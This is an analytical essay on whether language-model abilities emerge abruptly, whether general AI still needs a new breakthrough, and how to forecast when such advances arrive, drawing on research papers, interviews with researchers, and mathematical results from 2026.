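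Addition is clearly an emergent ability under Wei's definition, but it may not be one under Krakauer's. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found signs that a model doing three-digit sums stores digits as positions on a circle, which is the kind of compact representation Krakauer's team is looking for. But *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Google's Gemma-2-2b had not learned one general procedure for adding numbers. Neither study looked at GPT-3 or at what changed when its accuracy rose.

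### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a test gives credit only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

accuracy = p⁵

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
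|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As models grow, the first column could rise steadily and the third would fall just as steadily, while the second would still look like an ability that appears from almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the formula roughly matches the curves that other researchers had published.

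Small tests make the effect stronger. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time will get all five tokens of an answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test of 1,000 questions, it will probably score zero and look as if it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent emergence depends on the choice of measure, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the improvement with model size looked smooth. When they kept the strict measure but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, depended on two measures: one requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's first choice is correct. They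 then produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

This explains much of the addition case. The smaller GPT-3 models were getting more digits right well before they could reliably get a whole sum right. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because the two measures may also be the ones BIG-Bench used most.

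Berti and colleagues raise several objections. In a separate analysis, Schaeffer's team gave each set of results an emergence score:

score = (highest result − lowest result) / median step between one model and the next

Berti and colleagues say that a case had to score over 100 to count. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5 (85 / 10), although most people would call the last step a jump. However, the analysis of the 92% does not depend on this threshold. Berti and colleagues also object that accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% on the graphs that supposedly show smooth progress. It does, but the formula predicts this large rise, and Schaeffer's team denied only that it is mysterious.

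A better objection is that scores on some tasks jump even on measures that give partial credit. One example is French-to-English translation, which researchers scored with a measure called BLEU. But BLEU scores can also jump abruptly. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it has no four-word run.

Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On the exam questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can change by any amount. This probability stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, just as accuracy had. They also used the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which Schaeffer's team had found smooth improvement in LaMDA. The Brier score fell earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter. The models were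 learning to be less confident in their guesses, and had not yet learned any answers. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly before the ability being tested has begun to improve.

### Why a smooth measure gives little warning

Even where the mirage argument is right, it does not mean that anyone can predict when a model will become useful, because users usually need the whole answer to be correct. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

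Longer tasks make forecasting harder still. Suppose a short program takes 100 tokens and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.95 will write a working program 0.6% of the time. At 0.99 it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 0.999 about 90% of the time. Someone who forecasts 0.99 when the true figure is 0.95 is off by only 0.04 in per-token accuracy, but overestimates how often the program will work by a factor of about 60. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes the relationship harder to calculate.

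Wei and colleagues had already tried a smooth measure in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models' loss on the correct answers improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. The improvement in loss did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise sharply.

Multiple-choice tests make forecasting harder in another way, which Schaeffer and others examined in a later paper. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 is correct if every other option gets less. If that probability rises to 0.35 but one wrong option gets 0.40, the model is wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

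### Chance, averages and later tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that luck in training causes some of the jumps in ability. Developers start each training run from random parameters and usually train only one model at the largest size. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and others trained more than 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting parameters. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size.

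Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size and 90% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has an 81% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and would naturally conclude that the increase in size had produced the ability. For an individual model, though, the difference between success and failure is real. In a further experiment with language models partly retrained on exam questions, successful and unsuccessful models still formed two visible groups on a continuous measure.

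*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar in Pythia, a family of models that researchers can download at many stages of training. The task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already occurred once. Some of the smallest models never learned it, depending on their random start. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

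Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, looked instead at thousands of finished models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because averaging across families of models can hide them. If one family acquires an ability at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, the average will rise gradually even though each family jumped.

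### Predicting an ability before training

Researchers have had some success in predicting particular abilities. The methods that Berti and colleagues review mostly look for small signs of an ability in models that still seem to lack it:

- Hu and others let a small model try a problem again and again until it succeeds. This can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero, and they extrapolate the rate to larger models. They tested the method only up to 2.4 billion parameters.
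- Snell and others give small models extra training on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They use the size of this shift to estimate when an ordinary model will acquire it. The method works for models up to about four times the scale of those tested.
- Chen and others first predict a model's loss from its compute and then its test results from its loss. Their errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion.

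GPT-3's largest model used about 13 times as much compute as the version with 13 billion parameters. A method that can predict abilities only across a fourfold increase in compute could not have predicted the largest model's abilities from that smaller version.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the harder problem of forecasting individual training runs and includes a preregistered blind test. All of these methods still need someone to name the ability and write a test for it. They could have helped OpenAI predict addition, which is easy to think of, but they do not identify abilities that nobody has thought to test, including dangerous ones.

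### Mechanisms behind a jump

Researchers have found a cause for the emergence of a few abilities. Zucchet and others studied what happens when a model has to learn to attend to one relevant token among many. The rest of the network gets little useful signal until attention is on the right token, and sharpening the attention helps little until the rest of the network has learned something. Progress is therefore very slow at first, but once either part improves, it speeds up the other and performance rises quickly. The theory implied that repeating the relevant token would shorten the slow phase. Berti and colleagues report that in experiments, repetition made learning two to four times as fast.

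Gu and others explain a different jump, in how many facts a model memorises. They mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, models learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A model has limited room, and training fills it with whatever reduces the loss most. Rare facts are not worth the space until the model is large enough. How often a fact must appear before a model with M parameters learns it should follow

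frequency needed ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α is the exponent for model size in the scaling law for web text. If α is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla law, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 22 times rarer. Gu and others confirmed the pattern with facts from Wikipedia in several families of models. The jump also appeared in loss, so a strict scoring rule did not cause it.

Yang and others come closest to what Krakauer's team asked for. They gave models patterns such as "A B A" with arbitrary words in place of the letters. Parts of the early layers turned the words into abstract symbols, parts of the middle layers worked out which symbol should come next, and parts of the later layers turned it back into a word. The researchers could read the symbol from the model's activations more than 98% of the time, even for words they had not used before. They found this mechanism in three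 modern model families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. It was not robust in four versions of GPT-2, which also did badly on the task. GPT-2 is smaller, but it is also older and had different training data, so size may not explain the difference.

The work on attention and on memorised facts counts as a small explanatory advance because each account correctly predicted something new. Nobody has a comparable account of why GPT-3 became good at addition between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue for an internal mechanism.

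### New abilities without new ideas

The best case for crediting scale alone comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that it might have failed because it reads only from left to right, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so a larger model was enough without the proposed change.

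Other cases in the same catalogue needed an idea as well as scale. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers to mathematical word problems only at about 68 billion parameters, but someone had to invent that technique before the larger model could benefit from it. PaLM also succeeded at 62 billion parameters on some tasks that larger models had failed, which suggests that better data or design can replace some of the scale.

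It is also unclear how many new kinds of ability came from scale. Lu and others tested four families of models on 22 tasks with no examples in the input, and found that apparent emergence vanished on all but two of the tasks. They concluded that larger models had mainly become better at learning from examples. Berti and colleagues object that newer models can do far more than those in the study. But the newer models were also trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, so their success doesn't show that scale alone produces new abilities.

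Past jumps do not guarantee future ones. Wei and colleagues warned that some abilities might never emerge, and Du and colleagues say the same about new thresholds. In 2022, Wei's team listed chess and challenging mathematics among the tasks on which even the largest language models did no better than chance. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams describes, so current failures are a poor guide to permanent limits. However, developers reached that point with new training methods as well as larger models.

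The sceptical inference is partly sound. Surprise depends on what people knew beforehand, and someone who had tracked GPT-3's accuracy digit by digit would have been less surprised by its arithmetic. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His paper is more careful and says that nothing in it shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

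A discovery can come before its explanation. In 1911 the physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury loses all its electrical resistance when it is cold enough, but physicists had no satisfactory explanation until 1957. Similarly, a model's sudden ability to do sums can be a capability jump without being an explanatory advance. Finding out later that its accuracy on individual digits had risen smoothly would help to explain the jump, but would not change what the model can do.

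Whether a result is a capability jump depends on the earlier trend over time, so a steep curve against model size is not enough to show one. OpenAI published all the sizes of GPT-3 together, when the largest previous language model had 17 billion parameters. If companies had first released models with 30, 60 and 100 billion parameters, people might have seen each one get a little better at addition.

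## Whether general AI still needs a breakthrough

Sceptics who say general AI needs a breakthrough usually mean a new technique rather than a new theory. Some expect another enabling method as important as the transformer, while others think something else will have to replace language models. Their opponents mostly accept that today's models have gaps, but expect ordinary improvements to close them.

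### What the sceptics think is missing

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever discusses why models pass very hard tests but have had much less economic effect than their scores suggest. His main explanation is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He describes a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces another bug, and when the programmer points this out, it brings back the original one. Sutskever, who now runs a research company called Safe Superintelligence, helped create AlexNet and was a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, so his doubts don't come from a distrust of neural networks.

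He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who did very well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspects that developers may make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on.

Sutskever accepts that evolution has prepared people's brains to learn vision and movement faster than models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because even a five-year-old can recognise cars well enough to drive. But our distant ancestors didn't do algebra or write software, and people still learn both reliably from far less material than a model needs. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could probably use it too.

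This argument is suggestive, but mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, that evolution did shape. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case compute would explain part of the gap. He has a view about which machine learning principle is missing but won't describe it, so outsiders can't judge it.

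He thinks 100 times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He also expects a lot from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but the usual way of training reasoning models scores only the final answer and applies that score to every step. Still, he says developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so the missing principle has to be something more fundamental.

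Finding such a breakthrough might not take much compute. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

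Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified his position. The Decoder (2025) reports him as saying that present methods will keep improving models and that progress won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. His clarified position is harder to refute, because steady progress no longer counts against it. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* points out that Sutskever has a commercial interest, since his company has far less money than its competitors and benefits if ideas matter more than scale. He has also dated the age of scaling inconsistently, telling Reuters in 2024 that it was the 2010s and saying a year later that it ran from 2020 to 2025.

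Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, thinks AI needs a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings and how its own actions would change that. Text is easier to predict than video in one respect, because a model can assign a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary but not to every possible next frame. LeCun's designs therefore predict an abstract summary of the next frame and ignore details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

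He supports this with an estimate of how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. If the comparison is fair, children learn from richer data and are not especially efficient learners. Sutskever, by contrast, believes that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data a model uses. People who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, which counts against LeCun's explanation, although they can hear, touch and act on the world.

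Acting may be more important than watching. In a report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society, a panel of researchers argues that an agent that only watches will typically learn correlations, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. The panel adds that the agent does not strictly need a body to do this. LeCun's proposal would be a disruptive advance within AI because language models would no longer be central, but it would keep deep learning.

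In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus repeats his long-standing argument that scaling will not produce AGI and that developers need new architectures. He favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs follow explicit rules. A symbolic program for multiplication works for numbers of any length, while a network that learned from examples may fail on longer ones. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the hope that such hybrids could match or surpass human intelligence.

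Both halves of the hybrid Marcus proposes already exist, so it requires a good way of combining them more than an entirely new discovery. Today's agents write and run programs, and mathematicians use them together with software that checks proofs. Marcus has counted such tools as support for his view. But if a language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid, companies have already found at least a crude version of what he says is missing.

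Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks the gap between language models and general AI lies in how they learn. A brain learns by reinforcement throughout life, and a person can master a new subject without a teacher marking every answer. A language model does most of its learning by predicting text, and then its parameters stop changing. Byrnes used to say that language models would reach a plateau, but he withdrew the word "plateau" in June 2026. He pointed out that chess programs get stronger every year and will still never take over the world. He thinks language models may similarly keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter.

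Of the views in this section, the writer Yarrow Bouchard's requires the most breakthroughs. Bouchard thinks AGI has to wait until researchers have solved six problems in basic research: planning in nested steps, learning continually, learning from video, learning from little data, generalizing to unfamiliar situations, and being reliable. In Bouchard's view, language models have brought no progress on any of them. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, illustrates the problem of learning from little data. It started from 971,000 games by human players, or about 18 years of continuous play if a game lasts ten minutes, and then trained for the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself.

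Sutskever, Marcus and LeCun agree that something is missing but disagree about what, so their agreement supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Sutskever wants a single principle, Marcus wants to add components from an older tradition, and LeCun wants to replace the core of the system. If LeCun is right that prediction from video is the key, Marcus's hybrids may be unnecessary. All three could be wrong that language models won't lead to AGI, even if each is right that the others' proposals won't.

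### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence that experts side with the sceptics comes from a survey for the same AAAI report, published in March 2025. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They volunteered, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers. Probably only a small minority of them build the largest models.

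Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. AAAI also found that 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. That is only about 160 of the 475 respondents, so the result is weaker support for Marcus than the percentage alone suggests.

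News reports changed the survey's main question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said that 76% of respondents had doubted the scaling of large language models. The actual phrase was "current AI approaches", which also covers image networks, game-playing programs and everything else then in use. A respondent who doubted all of these would also doubt language models alone, so the error does not reverse the result, but it does make the survey look like a judgment of one technology.

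The word "scaling" matters more because it excludes every new technique, however small. A researcher who thought AGI needed one modest addition to language models would have given the same answer as one who thought the field should start again. The survey is therefore good evidence that few of these researchers expected larger versions of the same systems to be enough, but poor evidence of how large an advance they thought was missing.

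The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning and built agents that work for hours. A respondent might classify these systems as scaled-up versions of 2025 approaches or as new approaches. If today's methods led to AGI, people on both sides could therefore cite the survey as support.

### The case for known methods

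Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in 2016 for AGI that is built with known techniques and reveals nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. The leaders of the largest AI companies now defend something close to the view that known techniques are enough. At Stanford in 2026, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said of large language models (LLMs), "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He was answering LeCun, among others, and accepted that world models matter for robotics. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had recently made similar remarks, according to the same report.

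The best argument for those who think scaling is enough is that researchers have underestimated it before. Altman thinks a generation of researchers held AI back because they were too sure of what scaling could not do. The Word in Context test partly supports this, since a larger model was enough to succeed on it. Altman also cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture as evidence that language models can find new knowledge. But he said that they "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need a lot of judgment.

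Developers can also change the training method when one source of improvement weakens. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* argues that when gains from pretraining slowed, techniques for training models further and using more compute at run time kept progress going. It suggests that if AI can check the output of other AI, models might learn by competing with themselves, as programs did to master Go.

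This flexibility is a strength of the approach, but it makes the claim hard to test. Hardly anyone now defends pure scaling, meaning pretraining a larger network on more text and doing nothing else. Sutskever has heard that companies already use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If a new learning method appears next year, believers can call it an ordinary improvement to deep learning while sceptics call it the missing breakthrough. People could have had the same dispute about the transformer in 2017.

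Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is between the two camps. Marcus counts him among those who no longer believe in scaling alone. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis considers gains on standard tests narrow optimisation and thinks a real AGI must be capable of original thought. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has several technical limits to overcome. But according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in October 2026 that he saw hard problems and no insurmountable ones, and he shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years. In April he had named compute as the largest bottleneck.

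Hassabis has proposed testing an AI's originality by giving it all the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity, without hints. This test is more precise than most demands for "real" intelligence, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little to learn from, though Sutskever could reply that Einstein had read even less.

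New methods may also matter after AGI. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: paradigm shifts, scaling, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. So someone can expect a new paradigm eventually and still think AGI will come first.

### Altman's remark about a new architecture

In February 2026 Altman told students at Stanford, "I bet there is another new architecture to find," and said the gain would be as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Marcus presented this as a concession that AGI needs major breakthroughs beyond scaling.

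When asked at TreeHacks which area of AI was now as underrated as OpenAI had been in 2016, Sam Altman suggested looking for a new architecture, because models had finally become clever enough to help with the search. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in the same talk he told second-year students AGI would exist by the time they graduated. He did not make this prediction conditional on finding a new architecture.

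Marcus also calls the remark a significant retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. That description is hard to reconcile with a prediction of AGI within a few years. The remark does show that Altman thinks the transformer can be greatly improved on, and that he would look to research as well as larger data centres to do it. Marcus is right that Altman had not claimed to have found the improvement.

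### New mathematics

The strongest evidence since these arguments began comes from mathematics. In 2022, language models still scored at chance level on a hard mathematics test. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on which a mathematician at Anthropic worked with AI, followed in November.

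These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people already know, at least in any sense that matters to a mathematician. Nobody had written down the proofs before, and a computer has checked every step.

LeCun used to argue that a long enough answer is almost certain to fail, because every token carries a small, independent chance of a fatal error. With an error rate of one in 10,000, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be right about 0.005% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument fails because models can notice a mistake and go back, and an outside program can reject a bad step. Agents now complete tasks that would be practically impossible if every mistake were fatal.

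The AI's originality is less clear. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an extremely difficult plan whose central idea came from people. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao, who described the proof that month, reports that they relied heavily on AI, so its ideas and calculations are also hard to credit to either people or AI alone.

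Work on a different problem gives some support to Hassabis's point about originality. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation studied in number theory, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can rise without limit.

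The searches improved a record by using an old idea very well, without supplying a new one. That is a limit, but human mathematicians hadn't solved the problem in decades either. A single unsolved problem can't show that solving it requires a better learning method.

The mathematical results are consistent with Sutskever's claim about generalization. Proofs are easy to check, so developers can train models on them intensively. Similarly, a student who had practised mathematics for 10,000 hours might prove new theorems and still be a poor manager. His claim also fits weaker results outside mathematics, such as the test designs that METR's staff found useless and the gap that Naam found between benchmark trends and companies' internal data. But the claim predicts little if every success can be attributed to practice. A fair test would be to train a model in one field and measure its improvement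 in another field that its developers had excluded from training.

### Six problems, tested

Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. This claim is easier to check, because clear progress on one of them would refute it.

| Problem | Evidence by December 2026 | The claim of no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in nested steps | Agents break software and research tasks into parts and work for hours | Failed for work on a computer, open for physical tasks |
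| Continual learning | Agents keep notes, but lasting changes to a model's parameters are still difficult | Largely stands |
| Learning from video | Most of the progress has come from other kinds of network | Stands for language models, fails for AI as a whole |
| Learning from little data | Models learn new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on trillions of tokens | Failed for new tasks, stands for pretraining |
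| Generalization | Models produce new proofs, in a field where they have had a lot of practice | Too vague to test |
| Reliability | Agents complete longer tasks at the same rate of success | Failed, though a large gap remains |

In 2020, GPT-3 could already learn tasks from a handful of examples, so the claim about data was too strong. Some of the best work on video is LeCun's. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. That is far from running a household, but it used a method LeCun had proposed years before, so at least part of his missing idea already exists in working form.

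How much reliability is missing depends on the standard. Bouchard suggests that some jobs need a success rate of 99.999%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours by METR's estimate. If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its chance of success on a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/12)

On this assumption, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.999% of the time only on tasks of less than a second. The real relationship is more complicated, and newer models do better. People don't complete 12-hour programming tasks with 99.999% reliability either. Still, a model can improve for years on METR's measure and remain unsuitable for work where mistakes are very expensive and hard to spot.

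Marcus has made some of the most testable predictions. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and said he would concede if it managed three. One was to convert any published proof into a form that a computer can check. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are substantial progress towards this. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. That looks much harder, since AAAI's panel wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet build an embodied agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. The panel also saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one, and thought that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

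### Learning after training ends

Continual learning is still the most convincing item on these lists of missing capabilities. When someone teaches a language model a company's procedures during a conversation, the instructions stay in the model's input and its parameters don't change, so a new conversation starts without those instructions. Developers work around this by giving models longer inputs and letting agents write notes to files that later copies can read.

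Notes work well for facts and instructions but are less obviously a substitute for skill. A surgeon's written notes would help a beginner, but the beginner would still lack the skill the surgeon gained through years of practice. Developers would normally have to change a model's parameters to store a skill permanently. The same parameters support many abilities, so changing them to teach the model something new can damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

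In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT described one attempt at a solution. Their model reads a new text, writes its own training examples from it, and updates its parameters on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for examples that lead to better answers later. The model learned to write more useful examples, but as it took in more texts, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

For Sutskever, this gap affects what AGI means. In the interview with Patel, he said a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. He pictures a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If AGI is defined by this ability to learn, it requires continual learning, but a model trained in advance on nearly every job might qualify without it if AGI is defined by how many tasks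 a system can do.

Patel says the ability would be so powerful because copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. It is still unclear whether the ability needs a new principle or only better notes and careful retraining. A company could find out by comparing an agent that had spent six months in a job with a fresh copy that had only the first agent's files. If the copy did equally well, the lack of lasting changes to the parameters would matter little for that job. If it kept making a beginner's mistakes, Byrnes and Sutskever would have a much stronger case.

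### Reasoning models as the missing breakthrough

Some sceptics have seen the kind of advance they said was missing. François Chollet, a former Google researcher, had argued that language models could not adapt to new problems, and in 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the solver must work out and apply. Ordinary language models did very badly for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more compute. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough, though he did not think it was AGI. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public ARC puzzles, but earlier models had not come close even when developers trained them for the task.

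Byrnes said in 2023 that AI would need reinforcement learning in a much more central role to become dangerous, and that training from human feedback didn't count because it was only a finishing step. Reasoning models came closer to what he described. They spend much more of their training on reinforcement learning, but they start from a network that has learned to predict text, and their parameters still stop changing when training ends. Byrnes stood by his position in 2026. LeCun and Sutskever also think reasoning models leave the main gap open, because the training method works best where a program can check the answer.

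Reasoning models therefore count as the missing breakthrough for a sceptic who wanted AI to work through unfamiliar problems, but not for one who wanted it to learn from experience or understand the physical world. Both answers weaken the original argument. If training models to reason was a fundamental advance, premise 1 is false, because language models now contain one. If it was only engineering, engineering took language models from near-chance results in difficult mathematics to helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a sceptic needs a specific reason to think that more engineering can't solve the remaining problems. Continual learning is the best candidate, since developers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s and still mostly work around it.

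## Forecasting when a breakthrough will come

Even if general AI needs another breakthrough, the sceptical argument still depends on premise 3, that such advances are distant or that nobody can predict when they will come. Only the first claim implies that there are decades to prepare, because an unpredictable breakthrough might come next year.

### Estimating the wait from the last gap

In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never be AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of that size. He expects to wait sixteen years for one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

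The rule can also give the chance of a shorter or longer wait. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so that the share of the gap already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years if that share is at least T/(T + t), which has a probability of

chance within t years = t / (T + t)

With T = 9, the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. With T = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still expect a 25% chance of getting it within three to five years, "about as long as the LLM-only crowd think things will take".

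That comparison is a little unfair because it sets the optimistic end of one forecast beside the typical value of another. With T = 9, the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander has a good answer to anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away, but he has not shown that needing a breakthrough makes no difference to the date.

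### Starting dates, assumptions and delays

The result depends heavily on which advance T is measured from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024. If they were as important as the transformer, T is 2 and the chance of another such advance within three years is 60%. If only the invention of neural networks counts, and it is dated to 1957, T is 69 and the chance reaches 25% only after 23 years. The formula doesn't determine which date to use, so people who disagree about what counts as a breakthrough will also get different forecasts.

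Alexander's list was also easier to write in 2026 than it would have been earlier. In 1976, nine years after networks with several layers appeared, the formula would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985. The next one on the list came in 2010. In 2016, the formula would have given a 14% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within a year, and the transformer appeared the next year. Both cases are consistent with the formula because it allows for long and short waits, which also means it rules out little.

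People tend to ask about the next breakthrough when AI is in the news, often because there has just been an advance, so today isn't really a random moment either. One month after the transformer paper, the formula would have given a 50% chance of an equally important advance within another month, which is absurd. The same formula follows if one assumes a constant yearly rate of advances, treats every possible rate as equally likely, and then observes T years without an advance. But treating every rate as equally likely gives far too much weight to very high rates, and only a long wait without an advance corrects this.

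A simpler assumption is that such advances come at random, on average once every nine years:

chance within t years = 1 − e^(−t/9)

This gives a 28% chance within three years, close to Alexander's figure. The two assumptions differ more over longer periods. Within 27 years, the constant rate gives a 95% chance and Alexander's formula gives 75%. Anyone who thinks the chance in the next three years is close to zero therefore has to argue that advances have become much rarer.

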